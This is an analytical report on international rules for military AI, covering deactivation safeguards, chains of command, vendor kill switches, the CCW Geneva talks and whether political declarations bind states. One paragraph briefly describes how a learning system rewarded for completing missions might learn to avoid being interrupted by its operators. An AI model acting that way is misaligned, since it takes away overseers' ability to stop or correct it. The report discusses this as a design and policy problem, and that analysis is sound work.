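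There's a reasonable case for the looser wording. Armies have long used rockets and shells that nobody can recall, and it would be odd to ban a guided missile that can't turn back while allowing an unguided one that can't either. But a shell lands within seconds or minutes, near where its crew aimed it, while an autonomous drone may search for hours and choose a target that no one anticipated. The drafters could have allowed for both kinds of weapon by asking for a means of deactivation wherever a system operates long enough for someone to use it, rather than turning the whole requirement into an example.

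Some accounts of the Declaration still describe the stronger rule. In the description that Steene and Jenks quote, high-consequence applications are "capable of being deactivated if they demonstrate unintended behavior". This makes deactivation a requirement again rather than an example, and limits it to high-consequence systems, though paragraph J covers all military AI. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* paraphrases the safeguards as including, if need be, "a kill switch so humans can shut it off", though the text doesn't mention a switch or specify that humans do the deactivating.

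### Who can use the switch, and how quickly

If a state does build in a means of deactivation, paragraph J doesn't specify who should hold it or who may order its use. The operator is the obvious candidate to hold it, but it could also be a commander at headquarters, a technician or the manufacturer. The person who holds it may not have the authority to decide when to use it. For example, a soldier might have a button within reach but standing orders not to press it without a colonel's permission.

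Either choice carries risks. If any operator can shut a system down, the response to a fault is fast, but a nervous operator might switch off an air-defense battery during an attack. If only a general can do it, mistaken shutdowns are rarer, but the general may be unreachable. The Declaration gives states no guidance on which to choose. When the endorsing states set up working groups in March 2024, they put paragraph J with the paragraphs on defined uses and testing, in a technical group that Breaking Defense calls "assurance". They put the provision on senior officials in a separate group on oversight. The arrangement makes sense for engineers, but it separates the question of how to build a switch from that of who has authority over it.

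Deactivation does not have to involve a human. Steene and Jenks's example of a safeguard is the AI-enabled self-destruct system on a space-launch vehicle, which monitors a rocket and can destroy it when something goes wrong. They prefer it to human monitoring because it reacts much faster and so leaves a wider margin of safety. Their example fits the Defense Innovation Board's original observation that people "cannot be 'in the loop' all the time" because of the number of interactions, the time available and the cost. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* describes the board as moving beyond reliance on human decision-makers.

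An automatic safeguard is often better than a human operator, who may need half a minute to react to a fault that does its damage in two seconds. But automation moves the decision to whoever sets the conditions for a shutdown, probably months earlier and far from any fighting. The safeguard will destroy working systems if an engineer sets the threshold too low, and act too late if the threshold is too high. Paragraph J has no standard for speed, so a state has to work one out from the word "appropriate".

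A system that learns can be difficult to switch off, even when the right people control the switch. The Defense Innovation Board notes that it is "no easy task" to interrupt a continually learning system without making it learn the wrong lesson. For example, a program that earns a reward for completing missions might learn to avoid situations in which operators interrupt it. The board cites research on "safe interruptibility" showing that some learning programs can learn optimal behavior despite interruptions. It also recommends designing complex systems so that engineers can isolate a failing part, and building systems that detect when conditions no longer match those they were built for. Such a system could then prompt an operator for guidance or halt.

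### A drone that loses its link

Suppose an army sends an armed drone to find and attack enemy air-defense radars within a rectangular area. An operator follows the flight over a radio link and has an abort button. After twenty minutes, enemy jamming cuts the link. A few minutes later, the drone's software mistakes a civilian airport's radar for a military one.

Losing the link may not be the kind of failure paragraph J covers. The Pentagon's 2012 directive, which FAS's *Weapons Autonomy* quotes, lists jamming among the possible causes of failure in a weapon. Under the Declaration, though, a state could argue that only the radio has failed and the AI is working normally. If the designers programmed the drone to continue alone after losing contact, doing so is intended behavior, and nothing has yet happened to trigger a response.

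The mistake about the airport is different, because the army wanted to attack only military radars. The drone is now showing unintended behavior, but the operator can't see it and the abort button doesn't work. What happens next depends on the instructions the drone already carries.

| Instruction for a lost link | Effect on the airport | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the mission | The drone attacks it | Nobody can intervene |
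| Circle without attacking until the link returns | No attack | The drone may run out of fuel and fall somewhere dangerous |
| Fly back to base | No attack | The enemy can send drones home by jamming them |
| Self-destruct | No attack | The army loses the drone, and debris may hit people |

Paragraph J doesn't rank these options. On Steene and Jenks's approach, the first would be hard to justify without further safeguards, because an attack on a civilian airport is among the most serious failures possible. A radio-only abort button would hardly be enough for a drone that the army expects to fly through jamming. An unarmed drone taking photographs could reasonably continue, since a wrong photograph does little harm.

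The army might object that a drone that stops attacking whenever it loses contact is useless against an enemy with good jammers. The army could then let the drone keep attacking under stricter limits, such as a deadline after which it must stop and a list of places it must never attack. The edge of the rectangle wouldn't protect the airport, which is inside it, but putting the airport on the list would. These limits also don't depend on the software that made the mistake. If that software had to check its own identification of the radar, it might repeat the error with high confidence.

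The February wording wouldn't have settled the case either. The drone had a means of deactivation when it took off, so the army could say that its engineers had built in the ability. Critics could answer that an ability the enemy can remove with a jammer barely counts as one. Their argument would have been stronger than under the November text, but the February clause did not mention lost communications.

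Suppose the link comes back while the drone is heading for the airport at 40 meters per second. The operator takes 10 seconds to understand the situation and another 20 to get permission from a superior. In that time the drone covers 1.2 kilometers, including 800 meters while the operator waits for permission. If the airport is closer than 1.2 kilometers, the drone reaches it before the operator is allowed to deactivate it.

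### Safeguards in the REAIM documents

The REAIM documents have no clause on deactivation and rely on more general safeguards. The REAIM Call to Action mentions "appropriate safeguards and human oversight" in one paragraph but doesn't say what the safeguards should do. Its remark about people's limited time and capacity is a good argument for automatic shutdowns in fast-moving situations, but the document doesn't draw that conclusion.

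The REAIM Blueprint for Action is closer to paragraph J. It calls for safeguards "to reduce the risks of malfunctions or unintended consequences", including those that come from biased data or algorithms. A state could meet this with an off switch or with better training data. This differs little in practice from the November text of the Declaration, which also makes deactivation optional. Paragraph J draws attention to what a state will do after a deployed system starts to behave in unintended ways, whereas the Blueprint's safeguards are meant to make malfunctions less likely. The Blueprint mentions "continuous monitoring processes", but only among measures for further discussion.

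The REAIM Pathways to Action are the most explicit about the danger of losing control of a system, but they have no equivalent of paragraph J. They list "loss of control" among the risks of military AI and recommend that states consider "unanticipated, emergent behaviours". They also say that progress, possibly as far as artificial superintelligence, may outpace the methods for checking that systems are safe. Their remedies are testing, incident reporting, suitable human involvement and risk assessments that states keep up to date. These would help a state foresee a loss of control or investigate one afterwards, but the Pathways include nothing as specific as disengaging the system while one is happening.

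### Keeping the switch away from vendors

The US memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, deals with the opposite danger, that somebody outside the government might switch off a system the military needs. Section 2(c) requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" any AI system that American personnel depend on for their missions, not only weapons. The section also covers material changes to these systems made without the government's knowledge and approval.

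The sentence is ambiguous about approval. The words "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" directly follow "materially modify", so they might apply only to modifications, in which case a vendor couldn't have the ability to disable a system even with approval. The White House's fact sheet on the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), supports a looser reading, in which vendors may disable, degrade or modify a system with prior approval. So do the Council on Foreign Relations' analysis, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, and The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. The looser reading is more practical, because vendors often have to repair and update their software.

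The clause seems to stem partly from a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, over the company's limits on military use of its technology. Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026) describes the memorandum as partly a response to that dispute. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, said that the passages on working with companies clearly reflect it, according to Puresource News. The memorandum names no company, and the fact sheet gives a more general reason: dependence on single vendors had left American forces exposed. The two explanations are compatible, because a company that sets conditions on the use of its model might be able to withdraw it if the military breaks them, and an armed force with only one supplier would have no replacement.

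Section 2(c) is compatible with paragraph J because a government can keep the ability to switch off its own systems while denying that ability to its suppliers. The memorandum also restores some of what the Declaration lost in November 2023, at least for the United States, by requiring that AI technologies be "designed to be" controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", but the corrective action doesn't have to be a shutdown.

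The two can still conflict in practice. A vendor that monitors its model across many customers may be the first to notice a dangerous fault. If it needs government approval to disable the model, the fault continues until someone approves. But a remote switch controlled by the vendor is a target for hackers, and a shutdown during an operation could be as dangerous as the fault. The government can reduce the delay by keeping its own means of shutting the model down and requiring the vendor to report faults immediately. Section 2(c) doesn't explicitly require either.

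Enforcement depends largely on contracts. Section 3(b) directs agencies to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the policy, with waivers of up to a year where national security requires them. Losing a contract is a strong deterrent, but the penalty comes after the vendor has acted, and under this wording a single shutdown might not trigger it. To make sure that a vendor can't disable a system, the government would also need technical measures, such as running the model on its own computers.

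Other endorsing states may have less bargaining power. If a small state buys a drone abroad, the manufacturer or its government might keep the codes that disable it. Somebody could then deactivate the drone, but not necessarily on the buying state's orders. Paragraph J doesn't rule this out. The February text suggested that states discuss how to apply its practices to their exports of military AI, but the November text dropped the reference to exports.

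## The human chain of command and control

An operator who can launch a weapon or deactivate a system still needs to know whose orders to follow. The Declaration mentions the people who give those orders only once, in its opening paragraph, which places military AI "within a responsible human chain of command and control". Diplomats in Geneva had already agreed on almost the same words in 2019, and the idea of responsible command appeared in the Hague Regulations of 1907. In each case the drafters wanted somebody to answer for what soldiers and weapons do, and weren't deciding who should be in charge.

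### The phrase in the opening paragraph

The sentence on the chain of command in the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is about accountability, and a chain of command is only one way to achieve it. The chain of command applies "during military operations", so it covers an officer who uses a targeting program in a campaign but not the engineers who trained the program or the officials who bought it. Training and purchase fall under paragraph C, on senior officials.

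"Responsible" could mean prudent or answerable. The second meaning fits better because the sentence is about accountability and the word has that meaning in the law of war.

"Human" is harder to interpret. Suppose a brigade has software that decides which artillery battery fires at which target. A colonel gave the general order and a lieutenant fires the guns, but the software makes a choice that a staff officer used to make. If every link in the chain must be a person, the brigade has broken the chain. If a person only has to answer for every decision, the chain is intact as long as the colonel answers for what the software chose. The looser reading is more likely, because the Declaration's description of AI includes making recommendations and directing other systems, and the text doesn't discourage armed forces from using AI for either.

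The phrase isn't in any of the ten lettered measures. Paragraph A calls on armed forces to adopt "these principles", which might include the opening paragraph, but the list of what endorsing states "will" do refers only to "these measures".

### The Geneva principles of 2019

States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties. In 2019 their Group of Governmental Experts agreed on eleven guiding principles. One of them calls for accountability for developing, deploying and using new weapon systems, including by operating them "within a responsible chain of human command and control". The Declaration changes the word order to "human chain of command and control" and applies the idea to all military AI, not just weapons. It doesn't cite the principles, but the United States had joined the consensus on them, and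 the wording is too similar to be a coincidence.

Another principle is that humans must keep responsibility for decisions on using weapons, since accountability can't pass to machines. The REAIM Blueprint repeats this idea.

A chair's summary from the same talks was more specific about the people involved. According to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*, one possible basis for consensus was that human operators and commanders should apply the law through a chain of responsible command and control. This formulation doesn't specify which decisions belong to the operator and which to the commander.

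### What the law requires of a commander

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, has required responsible command for more than a century. Under Article 1 of the Hague Regulations, militias and volunteer corps have the rights and duties of an army only if they meet four conditions, including having a commander who is "responsible for his subordinates". Article 43 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, defines all armed forces as forces under a command that answers to a party to the conflict for its subordinates' conduct. It also requires them to have a disciplinary system that enforces IHL.

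Under Article 87 of the Protocol, states must require commanders to prevent breaches of the Conventions and the Protocol, suppress them where necessary and report them. Commanders must also make sure, as far as their level of responsibility requires, that their troops know their legal obligations. A commander who learns that subordinates are about to commit a breach must take steps to stop it, and must start disciplinary or criminal proceedings, where appropriate, if they have already committed one.

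These duties depend on subordinates being people. A commander can't teach a drone the Geneva Conventions or court-martial it for violating them. If the drone hits a hospital, the commander has to examine the actions of the crew who launched it and the staff who chose the search area, as well as the commander's own orders. Article 57 of the Protocol, on precautions in attack, applies to those who "plan or decide upon an attack", whatever their rank, so a lieutenant who decides on a strike has the same duties as a general who does.

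The law doesn't settle who is entitled to command. Article 43 applies even when the enemy doesn't recognize the government or authority that a force answers to. Additional Protocol II, on civil wars, covers certain rebel forces "under responsible command", though the government they are fighting probably regards their commanders as criminals. A colonel who seizes a brigade illegally must still prevent its soldiers from committing war crimes. This makes sense, because civilians need protection whoever gives the orders. But it also means that a state can run its AI within a responsible chain of command, in the legal sense, without showing that the people in it are entitled to command.

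These articles do not bind every endorsing state. The United States, for example, never ratified Additional Protocol I. It does accept responsible command as a principle, and the Hague Regulations bind all states as customary law.

### Responsible, involved or named

The REAIM documents divide the subject differently, which an example makes easier to see. If a program proposes 60 targets an hour to a headquarters where a major has to approve or reject each one, the major has a minute per target.

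The state can keep the major responsible by ruling that the major answers for any unlawful strike. Keeping the major meaningfully involved is harder, because a minute may not be enough to check a target, and the headquarters would need either fewer targets or more majors. Naming the human means deciding that the major's approval counts, rather than the colonel's or the minister's. A state can do any one of these things without the others. The major is worst off when held responsible without being meaningfully involved, and so blamed for decisions that the program effectively made.

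| Text | A human is responsible | A human is involved | The text identifies the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration, November 2023 | Opening paragraph | Only indirectly, through trained users (paragraph G) | No |
| Call to Action, 2023 | Paragraph 6 | Paragraph 12, as oversight | No |
| Blueprint, 2024 | Paragraph 9(c) | Paragraph 9(e) | No |
| Pathways, 2026 | Paragraph 10 | Paragraph 12 | No, but paragraph 20 encourages clear chains of command |

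Paragraph 6 of the REAIM Call to Action is only a commitment to make an effort ("will work to ensure"). It also refers to humans in the plural, and paragraph 11 mentions the "distributed nature of military decision making". When a dozen people and several programs contribute to one strike, a rule that humans are responsible might apply to all twelve or to nobody in particular. The oversight in paragraph 12 is similarly unclear because the text doesn't specify who should oversee whom.

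The REAIM Blueprint treats human responsibility as a fact. Under paragraph 9(c), humans "remain" responsible for both the use and the effects of military AI, so a commander couldn't escape responsibility because an effect was unintended. Paragraph 9(e) adds human involvement in development, deployment and use, which is broader than the Declaration's reference to operations. But on the use of force, it mentions only "appropriate measures that relate to" human judgement and control, which is broad enough to cover either a training course or a rule that a colonel must approve every strike.

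Paragraph 10 of the REAIM Pathways puts responsibility on states as well as individuals. This creates a possible loophole, because a government could accept responsibility for an unlawful strike and pay compensation while no officer answered for it. The paragraph partly closes the loophole by calling on participants to avoid "accountability gaps". Paragraph 12 gives more guidance on human involvement than either earlier text. It makes the right amount depend on the operational context, the system's function and technical characteristics, the risks and benefits, and human factors such as training and fatigue. A headquarters applying this to the major would have to consider whether someone in the eleventh hour of a shift can still judge a target in a minute.

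*Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a research paper by staff of the German parliament (Deutscher Bundestag), discusses five criteria for effective human control: understanding the system, predictability, monitoring with a chance to intervene, effective means of intervening, and attribution of responsibility. These criteria would make "appropriate" involvement more specific, but they don't depend on rank, and a well-informed sergeant could meet them more easily than a distant general.

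Paragraph 20 of the Pathways comes closest to identifying the responsible human. It concerns "the delineation of clear chains of command and control to ensure individual responsibility" for operations with AI-enabled systems. To delineate a chain, a state has to work out who answers to whom. For the targeting program, an army would have to decide whether the major or the colonel approves targets. The paragraph also covers "relevant functions across the life cycles", so it could include the person responsible for a software update, whom the Declaration's phrase leaves out. It suggests digital forensics, documentation and after-action reviews, which would help investigators find out who really made a decision.

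Paragraph 20 invites participants to "encourage" clear chains of command, but does not commit them to having one. Paragraphs 10 and 13, on accountability and training, begin with the stronger "ensure". A state that followed paragraph 20 would still design its own chain and could put anyone at the top. The national focal point in paragraph 21 has no place in the chain.

### Two deletions from the Declaration

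The November 2023 revision removed two passages on human decisions. The first was the reference to "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the clause on the care that personnel should take. The opening paragraph still keeps a human responsible, but the text no longer calls directly on anyone to exercise judgment when a system is in use. This gives the major with a minute per target weaker grounds for complaint than the February wording did.

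The reason for this deletion is less clear than the reason for dropping the nuclear clause. Other governments may not have wanted to endorse a vague Pentagon standard, or the phrase may have seemed a poor fit for a text that also covers payroll software. Both explanations are guesses, but resistance from governments is at least plausible, since Israel, which endorsed the Declaration later, has objected in Geneva to some wording on human judgment and control.

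The other deleted passage was the nuclear clause. Inside Unmanned Systems quotes it as covering "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. Depp's explanation for the deletion concerns the legitimacy of nuclear arms, so it doesn't suggest that the governments involved wanted to let software decide on a nuclear strike.

The Blueprint's version of the clause, in paragraph 5, calls human control "especially crucial", where the February text used only "should". The clause covers actions before and after the decision. A human has to stay in control of software that helps inform a decision, such as by classifying a radar track as an incoming missile, and of a system that helps execute one, such as by transmitting the launch order.

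The decision in between is "sovereign", which leaves each state free to choose who makes it. In the United States the president alone can order a nuclear strike, while in India the power belongs to a council chaired by the prime minister. The clause fits both arrangements, and it would also fit a state whose leader had delegated launch authority to submarine captains, since captains are human. It has no rule on who takes over if the leader dies or whether a second person must agree.

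Taken literally, the clause doesn't even require a human to make the decision, though a state that left it to a machine could hardly claim human control over carrying it out. RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) reports that the leaders of China and the United States agreed in Lima in November 2024 that human beings, not AI, should make decisions on using nuclear weapons. They signed no formal agreement, but their statement matters because China had not endorsed the Blueprint. The statement also doesn't specify which human beings should decide.

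### A "lawful objective" in the American memorandum

NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, does define the chain of command, as the "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control "to accomplish a lawful objective". The definition doesn't use the word "human", but the word "individuals" excludes software.

"Properly designated" goes further than anything in the Declaration or the REAIM documents. An officer who takes over a unit without being appointed can be a responsible commander under IHL but isn't a properly designated one. The definition doesn't specify who designates commanders. In the United States, the Constitution and statutes determine that. The memorandum's opening section refers to the "constitutional chain of command" and describes a line from the democratic process through civilian and military leaders to the people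 who carry out a mission. The Declaration's supporters include monarchies such as Bahrain, so a multilateral text could hardly tie command to elections in this way.

The text supports reading "lawful objective" as either a condition or a description. If it is a condition, a line of officers pursuing an unlawful aim isn't a chain of command, and the memorandum's provision on AI systems that "respect the chain of command" would not protect their orders. If it is a description, the drafters assumed that American commanders pursue lawful aims. The definition also covers only the aim, not the means. Destroying an enemy headquarters is a lawful objective, but a commander could pursue it unlawfully by flattening a crowded apartment block next door.

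CFR points out that the memorandum leaves open whether the AI company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress judges what is lawful. In practice the executive decides first, because its officials apply the memorandum, and under section 7 the memorandum creates no right that a person could enforce against the government. An officer who refused an order as unlawful would need to rely on military law instead.

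Under Section 2(d), "commanders, directors, and heads of agencies" remain accountable at every level of command for keeping the use of AI within the rules on civil liberties, privacy and surveillance. The section identifies the responsible officials more precisely than any of the four declarations does, but for obligations that mostly concern Americans at home, not for strikes abroad.

### The draft text in Geneva

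The Geneva experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers only lethal systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, so the major's targeting program would fall outside it. The draft is much more detailed than the Declaration on human control of the weapons it does cover.

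The text's list of measures said that states "should" operate these weapons under a responsible chain of command and control, in which a human assesses the legal obligations. Its part on accountability said that states "must" ensure that individuals answer for the use of such weapons, in line with their existing obligations, including through "a responsible chain of human command and control". The word "human" describes command only in the second passage. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, responded in March in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that chains of command must always be human.

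Another measure would stop a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, such as its targets or search area, without human intervention. This would directly protect a commander's authority. But the draft doesn't require the person who intervenes to be the one who gave the orders, so a technician might qualify.

The draft's central standard was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the chair had moved it from the part on existing IHL to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The move makes it possible to argue that the standard would be new. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) disagreed about at least part of it, arguing that existing law already requires people to anticipate, direct and limit the effects of their weapons.

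#### From "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment"

In the last week of talks, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the chair proposed reversing the phrase to "control and human judgment". The new order may limit "human" to judgment, whereas in the old order it naturally describes both nouns. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, urged states to apply "human" to both control and judgment. It also asked them to keep the measures in paragraph 36 of the draft, including the responsible chain of command and the ability to deactivate a weapon.

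The automatic transcript published as United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records governments' reasons for their positions on changing the order of four words. Israel supported the change because the old phrase could suggest that humans keep controlling a weapon while it operates. Its delegate said people might instead exercise judgment through a system's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that keep a weapon lawful. Greece and Canada preferred the old wording but could accept the new one. Greece could accept it because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, and Canada on condition that the paragraph kept the human role in deciding how much control was necessary.

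Singapore's delegate raised a practical difficulty with an Irish proposal that people should be able to act on their judgment throughout a system's operation. Incoming threats can reach an air-defense system within seconds, too quickly for anybody to intervene meaningfully. The ICRC accepted that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, but held that people must control the weapon's effects in a particular attack, which they can do by limiting targets, area and duration. It treated the listed measures as a minimum that every state must meet, whereas Canada did not think states were obliged to take all of them.

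The ICRC's approach answers Singapore's objection well, since a commander can set limits before the missiles arrive. It works less well if the person who sets the limits is far away and circumstances have changed. Bangladesh's delegate similarly warned that wording that lets people exercise control "directly or indirectly" could make their involvement merely remote or procedural. In a chain of command, an officer who knows about the attack is involved in a different way from an engineer who chose a default setting last year.

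#### Adoption in September and deadlock in November

Shortly before the group adopted its report, Türkiye stated its interpretation of the text. According to the United Nations transcript of that meeting, its delegate said that the references to control and human judgment create no legal standards beyond existing IHL and don't require constant, direct human control. Türkiye also understood the text to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorized beforehand. The statement is unusual in mentioning authorization, but any human with the power to set the parameters could give it.

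The group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented it the following week to a committee preparing the CCW's review conference. In the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he lists a requirement for control and human judgment, and measures on responsibility and accountability, among the agreed elements. He doesn't mention the chain of command, so his summary doesn't show whether both passages on it survived. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs were gone, but didn't list them. Its complaint fits the *Washington Post* report of American and Russian pressure to remove safeguards.

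The experts had recommended that the review conference, which met from 16 to 20 November, endorse their elements and decide how to continue. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that states couldn't agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. They agreed to more talks instead. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and notes that the result left open whether future measures would be binding.

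Further talks could still produce a clearer rule on who must control an autonomous weapon, but Russia's position makes that difficult because the CCW works by consensus. Russia's delegate told the September meeting that human control is important for complying with IHL, but that each state should decide what form that control takes.

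## What an endorsement obliges a state to do

A state that endorses the Declaration or any of the three REAIM documents takes on no new legal obligation. This avoided the argument over whether new rules on autonomous weapons should be legally binding, which is partly why the Geneva talks have stalled. An endorsing state does make public promises, though, and other governments can criticize it for breaking them. How much they can fairly complain depends mostly on the verbs used in those promises.

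### What the verbs promise

The Declaration, which AGORA reproduces in full, has three levels of wording. The opening paragraph uses "must", but only for obeying international law that already applies. Measures A to J use "should". The Declaration then lists six things that the endorsing states "will" do.

In the first of the six commitments, the endorsing states promise to implement "these measures", meaning the ten measures they "believe" states should take. Without that promise, "should" would be weak, because a government can believe it should do something without doing it. If an endorsing state's senior officials never look at a dangerous system, the state therefore can't reply that paragraph C was only a recommendation, though a state that never endorsed the text can.

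But "will" doesn't make the measures any more precise. To implement paragraph J, a state only has to adopt "appropriate" safeguards, and the state itself first judges which safeguards are appropriate. The Declaration also sets no deadline, so a state that endorsed it in 2023 and has done little since could say it is still implementing the measures.

The second commitment is to make the endorsement public and release "appropriate information" about implementation. A state that said nothing publicly would break this commitment, but a state that issued a short press release about training and testing, without mentioning senior officials or deactivation, probably wouldn't. The remaining four commitments are diplomatic: supporting other efforts, continuing discussions, promoting and refining the measures, and engaging the rest of the world.

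AGORA's summary misleadingly describes the text as if it were a statute, saying that it "requires" endorsing states to keep military AI in line with international law and "mandates" oversight and testing.

The REAIM documents commit states to less. Most of the 25 points in the REAIM Call to Action either express a shared opinion ("we recognise", "we stress") or ask others to act ("we invite", "we call on"). The main exceptions are commitments to work to ensure human responsibility and to continue the global dialogue. Paragraph 19 invites states, largely the endorsing governments themselves, to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles.

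Teeratanabodee (2023) objected in *Inaugural Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain* that "merely inviting or welcoming" states to act might be too weak for such an urgent problem. Teeratanabodee suggested that governments draw up national or regional roadmaps and that the next summit check their progress. This arrangement wouldn't have needed a treaty, but neither of the later documents set it up.

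The REAIM Blueprint uses the verb "commit" three times, always for dialogue or help with capacity-building. In paragraph 10, the endorsers commit only to discussing a list of measures that includes "robust national oversight mechanisms" and "clear accountability frameworks".

The REAIM Pathways use stronger verbs, such as "ensure", "conduct" and "maintain". But in the phrase that introduces the whole list, the endorsers only "invite all stakeholders, as applicable" to do these things. A state that ignored paragraph 20 would therefore be declining an invitation to encourage clear chains of command.

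| Wording | Where it appears | What another state could fairly complain about |
|---|---|---|
| "must" | Declaration, on existing law | A breach of the law, which it could raise without the Declaration |
| "should", backed by "will implement" | Declaration, measures A to J | No measure at all, or one that is plainly inadequate |
| "will" release "appropriate information" | Declaration | Complete silence, or information that is obviously evasive |
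| "will work to ensure" | Call to Action, on human responsibility | No serious effort |
| "commit to" | Blueprint, on dialogue and capacity-building | A refusal to talk or cooperate |
| "recognise", "stress", "acknowledge" | All three REAIM documents | A policy or statement that contradicts the shared opinion |
| "invite", "encourage" | All three REAIM documents | Very little, beyond inconsistency |

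If an endorsing state fields an armed drone without any safeguard against failure, and no senior official has reviewed the program, a neighbor that has also endorsed the Declaration could say that the state has broken two promises. Under the Pathways, the neighbor could cite the paragraphs on testing and risk assessment, but the state could answer that it had only issued an invitation.

Governments act as if even this kind of commitment has political consequences. At A Coruña, several attendees told Reuters that uncertainty about relations between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements, according to the agency's report on the Indian news site ThePrint.

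### Why none of it is legally binding

Steene and Jenks state that the Declaration neither changes the endorsing states' existing legal obligations nor adds new ones under international law. They also quote an American fact sheet that calls the Declaration's contents "non-legally binding guidelines". The fact sheet lists among the Declaration's goals that states "commit to strong and transparent norms", so its drafters evidently thought states could commit to norms without being legally bound by them.

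The Declaration itself contains no such disclaimer. A lawyer who had only the text would have to infer that it is not legally binding from the word "political" in the title, the reference to "endorsing states" where a treaty would have "parties", and the absence of any clause on ratification or entry into force.

Texts like this are common enough that the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for developing and codifying international law, is studying them. In June 2026, the chair of its drafting committee presented a provisional definition in *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026). It covers written agreements between states, international organizations or both that "as such" create no rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law. The committee chose "participants" over "parties" to distinguish these agreements from treaties.

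The Declaration fits the definition well. The committee included the words "as such" to allow for a non-binding agreement having indirect legal consequences. Paragraphs C and J might come to have such consequences in three main ways.

### A promise that binds one state

A state can bind itself legally by making a public statement. Australia and New Zealand sued France in 1973 to stop it from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. While the cases were pending, the French president and ministers announced in a communiqué, press conferences, a television interview and a UN speech that the 1974 atmospheric tests would be the last. The International Court of Justice (1974) held by nine votes to six that these statements legally bound France, which left the Court nothing to decide.

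The court reasoned that a public statement binds a state if the state intends it to, even if no other state accepts it or gives anything in return. The form of the statement hardly matters, but the court interprets statements restrictively when they limit a state's own freedom of action. Once the obligation exists, good faith protects the states that rely on it, and the state that made the statement cannot arbitrarily reconsider it.

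The International Court of Justice decides for itself what a state intended. Australia's attorney-general had told the senate that the French foreign minister's statement "falls far short of an undertaking", but the court still found an undertaking. Someone could therefore argue that the Declaration is binding and that the American description of it as non-binding shouldn't settle the matter. The endorsing states publicly declared that they "will" implement the measures, and other states might rely on that.

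The argument fails mainly because the endorsing states did not intend to be legally bound. France had denied that existing law required it to stop testing, but according to the judgment it hadn't presented its new promise as non-binding. The United States presented the Declaration as non-binding from the start, and other governments endorsed it on those terms. The State Department told Breaking Defense that the United States "has committed to fulfilling" all the practices, which sounds like a firm promise, but in the same written answer it called them non-legally binding.

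Paragraphs C and J are also too vague to create an obligation. The International Law Commission's *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006), which draw heavily on the French cases, provide that a declaration creates obligations only if a state makes it in "clear and specific terms". France promised to stop atmospheric nuclear tests, which other countries could detect. Nobody outside a state could tell as easily whether its officials had overseen a system "appropriately" or whether its safeguards were "appropriate". Even if a court found an obligation, it might interpret it restrictively and require only some oversight and some safeguards.

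The Commission's commentary mentions a closer parallel to the military AI declarations than the French tests. In April 1995 the five permanent members of the Security Council made statements to the Conference on Disarmament as nuclear-armed states. States without nuclear weapons doubted that the statements were binding, and the Commission remarks that the content justified their doubts. A solemn public statement by powerful states on a military subject therefore does not necessarily bind them.

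A state could still bind itself on the same subjects. Under the Commission's principles, presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can commit their states in this way, and other representatives may have authority to do so within their fields. If a defense minister with that authority announced that no autonomous weapon would enter service without the minister's written approval, and that other governments could rely on this as a legal undertaking, the announcement would probably bind the state. The obligation would come from the announcement, which goes much further than paragraph C, and not from the endorsement.

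### Customary law

Customary law binds states without a treaty. The International Law Commission describes it as "a general practice accepted as law", a phrase from the Statute of the International Court of Justice. The Commission's members broadly agree that it has two elements: states behave in a certain way, and they do so because they think the law requires or allows it.

A political text can start this process. In 1945 President Truman proclaimed American rights over the continental shelf, the shallow seabed off the coast, and a new rule formed very quickly. According to the International Law Commission, other states responded with similar claims, and the 1958 Geneva Convention on the Continental Shelf took up the content of the proclamation.

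The Declaration is less likely than Truman's proclamation to lead to customary law. The proclamation asserted a legal right, and other coastal states had good reason to copy it because they gained seabed, whereas following paragraphs C and J means extra work for states. The endorsing states have also accepted a text that its sponsor describes as adding no legal obligations, so even if they all followed it perfectly, their conduct would not show that they thought the law required it.

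State practice would be hard to interpret. Senior officials in most defense ministries probably already supervise expensive weapons programs, but they do it to control costs and avoid scandals. States can follow paragraph J in so many ways that even widespread compliance wouldn't establish a rule on deactivation. Much of the evidence would also be secret. With almost 60 endorsing states, and Russia and China not among them, neither paragraph is close to becoming customary law.

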